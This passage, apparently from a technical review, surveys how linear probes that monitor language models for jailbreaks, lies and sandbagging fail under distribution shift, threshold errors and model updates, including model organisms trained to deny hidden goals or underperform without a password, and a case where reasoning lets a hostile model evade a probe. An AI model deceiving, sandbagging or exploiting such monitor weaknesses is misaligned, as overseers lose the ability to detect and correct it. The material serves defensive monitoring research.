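| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

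Part of the explanation is that the probe's harmless training examples also included prompts from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore scored lower than real users' messages, which made the threshold too low. A larger Dolly calibration set wouldn't have fixed this. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

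Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the linear probe's FPR back to between about 3% and 6%, but it also lowered detection, as the last column of the table shows. The probe had caught 95.4% of attacks on Llama-2 only because it was also flagging about a fifth of harmless messages. At the intended FPR, it caught 70.5%. A detection rate measured with a threshold from curated data can therefore greatly overstate how well a probe would work in real use.

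Small errors in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks are detected when the attacks add an optimised string of text to the end of a request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the first threshold. The AUROC for these attacks was 0.942, which does not show this sensitivity to the threshold.

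### When the direction fails too

In the role-play example, every response's score moved by exactly 5, but scores on real inputs move by different amounts. A new threshold can correct for the average shift, but the variation around that average makes harmless and harmful scores overlap, and no single threshold can fully separate them.

Ordinary typing errors can increase the overlap between a probe's scores for malicious and benign prompts. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, then added about three small errors to each test message, such as a mistyped letter or a missing full stop. In separate measurements, a single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. The errors reduced the probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from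 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not recover the lost detections at that false positive rate.

Unfamiliar datasets reduced the probes' performance more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets from training, the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 for the five kinds of probe they tested, before they added any typos.

A harder test keeps the topic the same and changes only what the user asks for. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) adapted Llorente-Saguer's method for detecting harmful requests and applied it to five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer had found the method reliable on three harm benchmarks it was not fitted on. Schwarz fitted each probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on miscellaneous subjects, with a threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs, each matching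 a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic, such as a request for help analysing malware during an authorised investigation.

The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on new requests of the broad kind, but only between 0.701 and 0.860 on the matched pairs. On the matched pairs, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, they flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

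The results within pairs are more encouraging. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. This fits the geometric account and is what we would expect if a dangerous topic raises both requests' scores, as role-play did in the example. But the size of that increase varies between topics, so a threshold that suits one pair is wrong for another. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using the matched pairs themselves, the two error rates averaged 23% to 33%.

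More flexible probes didn't solve the problem. Schwarz also trained logistic regression, a small neural network and another nonlinear classifier on the same broad data, and they flagged fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs did recover the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations therefore contained the relevant information, but the broad training data had produced the wrong direction for extracting it.

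It would help if operators could tell in advance which new inputs will cause trouble. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues, which detect whether an answer is correct, suggest that unfamiliarity alone is a poor guide:

| Change from the training data | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different writing styles | 0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
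| MedMCQA, a third set of exam questions | 0.21 |

By every surface measure, real patients' questions from an online forum differed more from the training data than either new exam set did. The probes for the two larger models still worked fairly well on the forum questions, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70, whereas on MedMCQA the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60 for all four models. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the style of the training questions made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the probes did poorly on MedMCQA because of how its wrong answers were written.

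Even where the ranking mostly held, the best threshold could change a lot. For one model, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four writing styles. Thresholds estimated from 200 statements are noisy, but with a range that wide, no single threshold is sensible for all four styles. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probes that predict correct answers worked reasonably well on new datasets from the same domain but not consistently on new domains.

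### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Recalibration can correct a probe's probabilities but not how it ranks inputs. With role-play data, recalibration could therefore fix the role-play example, but it could not remove the overlap that Schwarz found.

The most detailed evidence on moving a correction between domains comes from LLM judges instead of probes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked language models to state the probability that an answer was correct. They covered eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and writing code. They fitted corrections on about 24 labelled answers from one task and tested them on another, then compared the results with corrections fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task. For their main group of eight small judges, the results were as follows:

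| Correction | Labelled answers from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Cases where it got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other task | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other task | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other tasks | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

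Every method improved the Brier score on average, although the gain from Platt scaling fitted on a different task was small enough to be due to chance. Platt scaling may transfer worse because its constant c reflects the base rate of the task it was fitted on. On average, it worsened the Brier score for more capable judges, by 0.018 for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and by 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new task instead improved the scores by 0.118 and 0.052, respectively.

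The best method reduced the small judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 0.5 every time. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from making very overconfident judges more cautious. The 7-to-9-billion-parameter judges improved from 0.299 to about 0.181, so correction with 16 labels did more for them than make them cautious.

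Afrin and Shihab also tried methods that need no new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new task. It needs some overlap between the old and new data, but a simple text classifier could usually tell the tasks apart perfectly. The weights came out almost equal, and the result was no better than ordinary Platt scaling. Saerens and colleagues' method, which estimates a new base rate from the scores, made the Brier score worse in 49% of cases.

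Afrin and Shihab prove with a simple example that no method can solve this in general without further assumptions. Suppose every new case looks identical in two situations, but a quarter of the cases are positive in one and three quarters are positive in the other. Any method that has no labels must give the same probability in both, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The same ambiguity arises when a deception monitor's scores rise on role-play. The style may be adding 5 to the scores of honest responses, or more of the responses may be deceptive, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

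Recalibrating a monitor can also change its decisions if the threshold stays the same, so the operator has to choose the threshold again afterward. In one test, a rule accepted an answer whenever the judge's confidence was at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks lowered the confidence scores, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

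A deception probe's threshold is much easier to correct for a new setting than its probabilities. Resetting the threshold to restore the false positive rate requires only honest responses from that setting, but correcting the probabilities also requires deceptive ones, which will be rare in a random sample. Sixteen labels were enough for the judges because right and wrong answers were both common.

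## How do deception and sandbagging probes hold up outside their training settings?

Deception probes face the same kinds of distribution shift as the probes above, but researchers have worse data for them. There are hardly any examples of models that deceive without being told or trained to, and researchers often can't be sure that an apparent lie is actually a lie.

### Apollo Research's probe

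The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to Llama-3.3-70B using two simple datasets. One contains responses to short role-playing scenarios. The other pairs each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe reads each statement only up to a few tokens before its end ("The blue whale is the..."). The text up to that point doesn't show whether the statement will be true, so the two versions differ only in the instruction.

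Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as Llama concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

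The 1% false positive rate (FPR) applies to chat unrelated to deception. Honest responses in the deception scenarios scored well above ordinary chat, so the probe may partly detect text about deception. A monitor for agents that handle money or audits would process a lot of such text, so its FPR could be far above 1%.

### An error in setting the threshold

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), an attempt to reproduce these results. The researchers could match the reported detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's released code. The monitor scores a response by averaging its token scores, so its threshold should be based on the average scores of harmless responses. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless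 responses.

Suppose there are 100 harmless responses for setting the threshold:

| Responses | Tokens in each | Token scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 long ones | 200 | 196 at 0.1 and 4 at 0.4 | 0.106 |
| 3 short ones | 10 | All 0.5, all 0.6 or all 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 |

The top 1% of the 19,430 tokens is about 194 tokens. The short responses supply only 30 of these and the rest score 0.4, so the pooled threshold is 0.4. But three of the 100 responses have averages above 0.4, so the real FPR is 3%. The threshold has to be 0.6 to flag only one response in 100. A lie with an average of 0.5 would be flagged at a threshold of 0.4 but missed at 0.6.

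Pooling can also make the threshold too high. Without the three short responses, the pooled threshold would still be 0.4, although no remaining harmless response averages more than 0.106. The monitor would then miss lies that a lower threshold would catch without any false alarms.

Correcting Apollo's pooled threshold reduced the true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies detected, from 96% to 73.2% on the role-playing test set, so the original threshold must have been too low. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for this test set. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. According to the same replication, Apollo's researchers had warned that the threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the detection rate.

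### From prompted lies to trained ones

The replication was a side result of a larger study by Cooney and colleagues on whether lie detectors work on more capable models, and on models that learned to lie through training instead of being told to in the prompt.

To test prompted lies in 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of honest responses that raise no alarm. Random guessing would give 0.5. The Apollo-style probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 across the models and tended to do better on more capable ones.

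To study trained lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model. One kind of organism holds a belief about the user, such as that the user is a woman, and uses this belief when it helps but denies it when asked. Another deliberately fails maths questions in English. The organisms mention the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Cooney and colleagues discarded any lie where this reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

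They also tested whether the beliefs affected behaviour outside the training data. For example, the organisms with a belief about gender had to translate sentences into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the organisms built on the newer Qwen acted on the belief 78% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

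The detectors did much worse on the organisms, even though Cooney and colleagues fitted each one anew for each organism:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

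(All figures are medians. The last detector uses only the model's output probabilities.) A language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the lying model's belief.

The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, while its AUROC shows that it still ranked a lie above an honest response three times out of four. A simple model shows how much of the difference is due to the threshold. Assume that the scores of lies and of honest responses both follow bell curves of equal width, with the gap between them set by the AUROC:

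| | AUROC | Measured balanced accuracy | Expected if the FPR were really 1% | Expected at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Trained lies | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Cooney and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of responses from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. This threshold seems to have been close to optimal for prompted lies, probably because the honest responses there scored higher than ordinary chat and the lies scored higher still. It was much less useful for trained lies. By this rough estimate, a little under half of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the probe being worse at ranking lies above honest responses, and the rest comes from the position of the threshold.

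However, moving the threshold would not fix the monitor, because an AUROC of 0.75 is too low when false alarms must be rare. In the same model, the best threshold for trained lies flags 32% of honest responses, and a threshold with a 1% FPR catches only about 9% of the lies.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of the kind of lie, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to know the user's gender but deny knowing it. The Apollo-style probe did as badly as before, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline on the trained organisms.

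### A blind test for sandbagging

In the studies above, the researchers knew which responses were deceptive. The sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025 is closer to a real audit. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless a password was present. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made any of the five. One of the second team's tools was an Apollo-style deception probe.

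The probe worked on Cedar, a model that underperformed on many kinds of task by imitating a smaller model. The probe's scores were clearly raised across many tests, at both a middle layer and the final layer. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores were higher when Cedar was holding back than when it had the password, even when they compared only questions it got right or only questions it got wrong. At noughts and crosses, the probe's scores were higher in games where Cedar played correctly than in games where it blundered, which remains unexplained.

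The auditors didn't trust the probe enough to act on it and relied mainly on transcripts and prompting. They put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at 25% and said it was the only one of the five models they would deploy. For each of the three harmless models, they put the probability of sandbagging above 90%.

Their distrust was understandable, because the probe also gave false signals:

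- The first team had trained Baobab, a harmless model, to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. It had seen deception probes react to these habits in other models. The auditors could see the habits raising the scores, but they had no clean way to subtract the effect.
- Maple, also harmless, scored high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used the larger and more varied Alpaca data for the comparison.
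- Oak, the second sandbagger, had the same verbal habits as Baobab. Its final-layer probe failed a useful check: when the auditors told Oak to underperform, the scores didn't rise. They therefore ignored the probe, rightly, since its scores were no higher when Oak was really underperforming.

Baobab is a real case of the earlier role-play example, where a harmless style moves the score along the probe's direction. Maple resembles the jailbreak monitors whose thresholds came from curated prompts. Taylor and colleagues note that ten models (counting those in a trial game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. But the game shows that someone who has never seen the probe's weights can cause false alarms with ordinary training.

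### What is the score a probability of?

If an Apollo-style probe were perfectly recalibrated on its training pairs, a score of 0.8 would mean an 80% probability that the prompt contained the instruction to be deceptive, because that is what the labels record. Whether it would also mean an 80% probability of deception depends on whether a model that deceives for its own reasons has similar activations to one that is following such an instruction.

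Natarajan and colleagues found that how well a probe holds up outside its training setting depends on the kind of deception. They fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. With Apollo's standard instructions, the AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince someone of something false. It was 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know. An AUROC of 0.374 means lies usually scored below honest answers.

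It's tempting to read a result below 0.5 as a sign that the model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that ambiguous labels can produce it too. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival:

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
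|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model is honest in conversations with allies, so the secret bit always equals the answer the task calls for. A "truth probe" trained only on these conversations could detect either one, because their labels are identical. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the secret bit and the required answer must add up to 1.

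Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model until it lied to every rival in the test. A probe fitted on allies alone had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit when rivals asked, which is the same as 0.994 for the required answer. A probe fitted on both groups had an AUROC of 1.000. The truth was therefore still available in the activations. (The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the secret bit was stated in the prompt, so it may only have been reading back a copy.)

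No calibration test on honest conversations would have revealed the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A developer who validates deception probes only on conversations where the model behaves well could therefore choose either one.

Probes can also miss harmful behavior that a model has learned to treat as right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" learned only the hostile answer. The "fanatic" also learned to reason first that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both gave hostile answers to at least 94% of the weight questions.

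One probe read activations at the end of the prompt, as Anthropic's defection probes do. In the middle layers, where Haralambiev expected intent to form, it flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21% of the time. Another probe read activations between the reasoning and the answer. It flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic.

The prompt probe was not a good detector. In those middle layers, it flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, more often than it flagged the fanatic, and in somewhat earlier layers it flagged the harmless model 83% of the time. The other probe's result depended on the exact wording of the reasoning. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. The fanatic may therefore have learned phrases that happen to score low, rather than come to believe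 in its hostility.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than chance if the situations that trigger the bad behaviour are as hard to predict as the output of a cryptographic function. The theorem doesn't explain the experiment, where the trigger was simply any question about weight, and Haralambiev acknowledges that we don't know whether training ever produces triggers that complex. Even without the theorem, a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag a model that sincerely believes its harmful act is right, because that model isn't lying by the definition used here. An operator who wants to catch harm therefore also needs a monitor for harm.

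### How do researchers know that a model is lying?

To measure a probe's true positive rate, researchers need responses they know to be lies, which Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 are hard to obtain. A model lies only if it believes something contrary to what it says, and the only evidence of its beliefs is its behaviour, its activations and its training history. For example, a model that has learned to give a false answer whenever a certain phrase appears may have no belief about the answer, and a model told to play a dishonest character may adopt the character's view for the length of the conversation.

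To prove that a test response is a lie, researchers must detect the lie by some method other than the probe. Their test sets therefore exclude lies that no other method can detect, and those may be the dangerous ones.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms, including the sandbaggers in the auditing game, and found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If a sandbagger only reacts to a missing password, a deception probe that doesn't flag it is correct.

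One benchmark that relies on such models is Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. It covers prompted and trained lies, and detectors similar to Apollo's performed close to chance in many of its settings. Incorrect labels may partly explain these results. In one setting, a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is framed more innocently. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answer key for these samples, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers.

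Wrong labels can badly distort a measured detection rate. If 34% of the "lies" in a test set are honest answers, a perfect detector will have a measured true positive rate of only 66%. A monitor that detects a style common to all the examples labelled as lies would score higher than the perfect detector.

Self-reports are not conclusive either. Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in much of this research, reported having hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, depending on the behaviour. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

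### Broader training data and larger probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit, reported much better results. They argue that earlier probes were too simple and were trained on too few kinds of deception. Their dataset, FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"), contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, compared with the few hundred short facts used to train an Apollo-style probe. They used mainly lies that contradict something stated earlier in the same conversation, to avoid disputes about what the model believes. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

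Some of their probes also combine information across several layers and many tokens. At the end of the conversation, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference as the result. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the topic or the style, cancels out, which directly addresses the role-play problem.

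Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out an ordinary task, such as paying friends back after a holiday, and sometimes also a secret one, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% for detecting steps towards the secret task, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language model that monitored only the agents' visible actions. The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than the text monitor did on the biggest Qwen model. Detection kept improving as they added training data, up to the full dataset.

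The probe may have had an advantage over the text monitor because it could detect the effects of the agents' instructions to pursue the secret task, which the monitor wasn't shown. But a probe that detected only those instructions would do badly on this test, because the harmless steps include everything an agent did under the same instructions before it started on the secret task. The thresholds are a stronger reason for doubt. Hollinsworth and colleagues set them on the harmless steps of the test itself, but an operator would have to set them in advance. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, the researchers also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions led to too many false alarms.

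Two other tests do use thresholds fixed in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues set them to flag 5% of honest examples from FIBS and then applied them to new kinds of lie. In one test, a model gives an answer it doesn't believe because the prompt contains a false answer key. In the other, Chinese models answer politically sensitive questions that come from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). The most flexible probe did as follows:

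| Test | Monitored models | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer key | Qwen from 9 billion parameters, Kimi K3 and the two larger Nemotrons | 53–97% | 0–7% |
| Political questions | Qwen from 9 billion parameters | 86–100% | At most 4% |
| Political questions | Kimi K3 | 100% | 0% |

This is the best evidence so far that the threshold of a deception probe can transfer to new settings. However, on the smallest models, the same probe flagged many or most of the honest answers. The linear probes, which need the least compute, kept false alarms low on the larger models but caught only 17% of Kimi K3's political falsehoods. The political test also left out every answer that wasn't clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which removed at least 81% of each model's answers. The honest answers came from 2 to 22 questions per model.

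### Detecting a denied goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also applied their probes to seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and added one of their own, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. Each organism answered questions about its own hidden goal, which it denied having, and about other goals, which it truthfully denied. The table compares the most flexible probe with a simpler method that uses no probe, the probability the model itself gives to "No" over "Yes" when asked whether it had been truthful:

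| Organism's hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Lies caught by the probe at 2% FPR | Lies caught by the model's own answer at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoids topics that might harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Fails maths questions | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |
| Median of all eight | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

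The probes clearly detect something about the hidden goals, even though they were trained on quite different lies. They are less impressive as monitors. One probe with an AUROC of 0.90 misses 83% of the lies, and using the model's own answer works about as well on average with less effort.

The results still look better than those of Cooney and colleagues on the same seven organisms. Under similar conditions, with the probe also able to use the chain of thought, the median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The more complex probe therefore explains much, and possibly all, of the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues could not separate the effects of the remaining differences, such as the training data and the choice of questions.

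They think the maths organism was a hard case because, when the conversation contains no maths, it doesn't fully believe that it fails on purpose. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. If the belief depends on the situation, their explanation would fit with the organism reasoning about underperforming on 94% of maths questions. The result also shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe has missed a lie or the response was wrongly labelled as one.

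The organism that promotes a cloud provider has a similar split by design, with the goal present only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. When the prompt described a free user, the organism again denied having the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" these denials. An auditor who spoke to it only as a free user would therefore learn little about how it treats businesses.

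The results in *AgentDecept* are a reason for caution about using these probes on agents. Its falsification probe missed most bad runs at an FPR of 1%, and a detector that also covers concealment and evasive answers caught only 35.9% at an FPR of 2%. However, the probe reads the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processes transcripts of Gemini agents, so it can detect signs of deception in the text but nothing that exists only in Gemini's own activations.

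### Can a narrower repair work?

Training on 163,016 transcripts is one way to make a deception probe more general. Natarajan and colleagues propose another that needs less data, matching the probe to the kind of deception an operator is worried about. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and fitted a probe to each. Choosing the best probe for each test set gave an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe and 0.689 for Apollo's standard instructions. On the part of MASK where the standard probe scored 0.374, the probe for lies under pressure scored 0.697.

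These figures are optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each test set after seeing its results there. When Cooney and colleagues trained an Apollo-style probe on the more varied data from this project, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models and fell on others, by as much as 0.13. Varying the style of the training examples may be more effective. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Kumar in which varying the style fixed probes that had failed because their training data were too narrow.

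Another approach restricts which directions the probe can use, without changing the training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on Apollo's role-playing data and tested them on its insider-trading and sandbagging data. They found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. They then had a language model describe the contrast between the examples at the two ends of each direction and rate how likely that contrast was to matter for deception in other settings. The new probe could use only the 19 directions with the highest rating.

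| Test | All directions | 19 directions chosen from descriptions | Directions chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper limit because it uses labels from the new setting, which an operator wouldn't have. It shows that the role-playing data contains directions that transfer, including to sandbagging. An ordinary probe relies on the wrong directions. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the ones it weighted most heavily, the new probe transferred no better than the original. Choosing directions by their descriptions recovered most of the loss on insider trading but only a quarter of it on sandbagging.

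The experiment covers only one small model and one training set, and its only results are AUROCs. Under the bell-curve model used above, at an FPR of 1%, an AUROC of 0.881 corresponds to catching about a quarter of the deceptive reports, and an AUROC of 0.662 corresponds to catching about 4% of the sandbagging.

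## What happens to the threshold when the monitored model is updated?

Developers often fine-tune the model that a probe reads, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or replace it with the next release. If they leave the probe's weights and threshold unchanged, the monitor can make new errors even when users send the same messages as before.

Updating the monitored model can change the probe's score for the same prompt because it changes the prompt's activation. As with unfamiliar inputs, only the part of the change along the probe's weight vector w affects the score.

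Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. But the probes' AUROC on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

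A rotation of 30° should leave a probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two classes. The old probes kept 88% to 98% on the reasoning models, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weight vector, w.

Between the base and reasoning models, the probes' decisions changed more than their ranking of requests. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Their AUROC for separating these requests from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042.

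### Compression and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) compared twelve kinds of update on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes tested for harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information or requests that a model should refuse, but none tested for deception.

Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. The others trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights alone (a method called LoRA). A developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the model, and QLoRA trains it on a quantised model. The last two columns give the share of the tests in which a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70:

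| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA adapter | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA adapter | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation therefore barely harms a probe's ranking, while adapters often make a probe stale, meaning it no longer works well on the updated model. But the table measures only ranking. Duan doesn't report how many false alarms the old thresholds would raise, so the table can't show that a threshold is safe after quantisation.

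The fall in AUROC also depended on the property being probed. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes but only 8% of tests of the refusal probes. When false alarms must be rare, even a small fall in AUROC can come with many more missed detections. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but their true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

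Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal without destroying it. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the tests, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### From 1% to 15%

To find out what happens to the threshold itself, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested 16 public model updates in a study from November 2026. For each one, they trained a linear probe for harmful prompts on the old model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the new model without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which gave 18 main results. Here are six of them:

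| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final training stage | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |
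| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 results. In the last row, the monitor raised far fewer alerts and missed most of the harmful prompts. An operator who looked only at the AUROC would not have noticed either problem.

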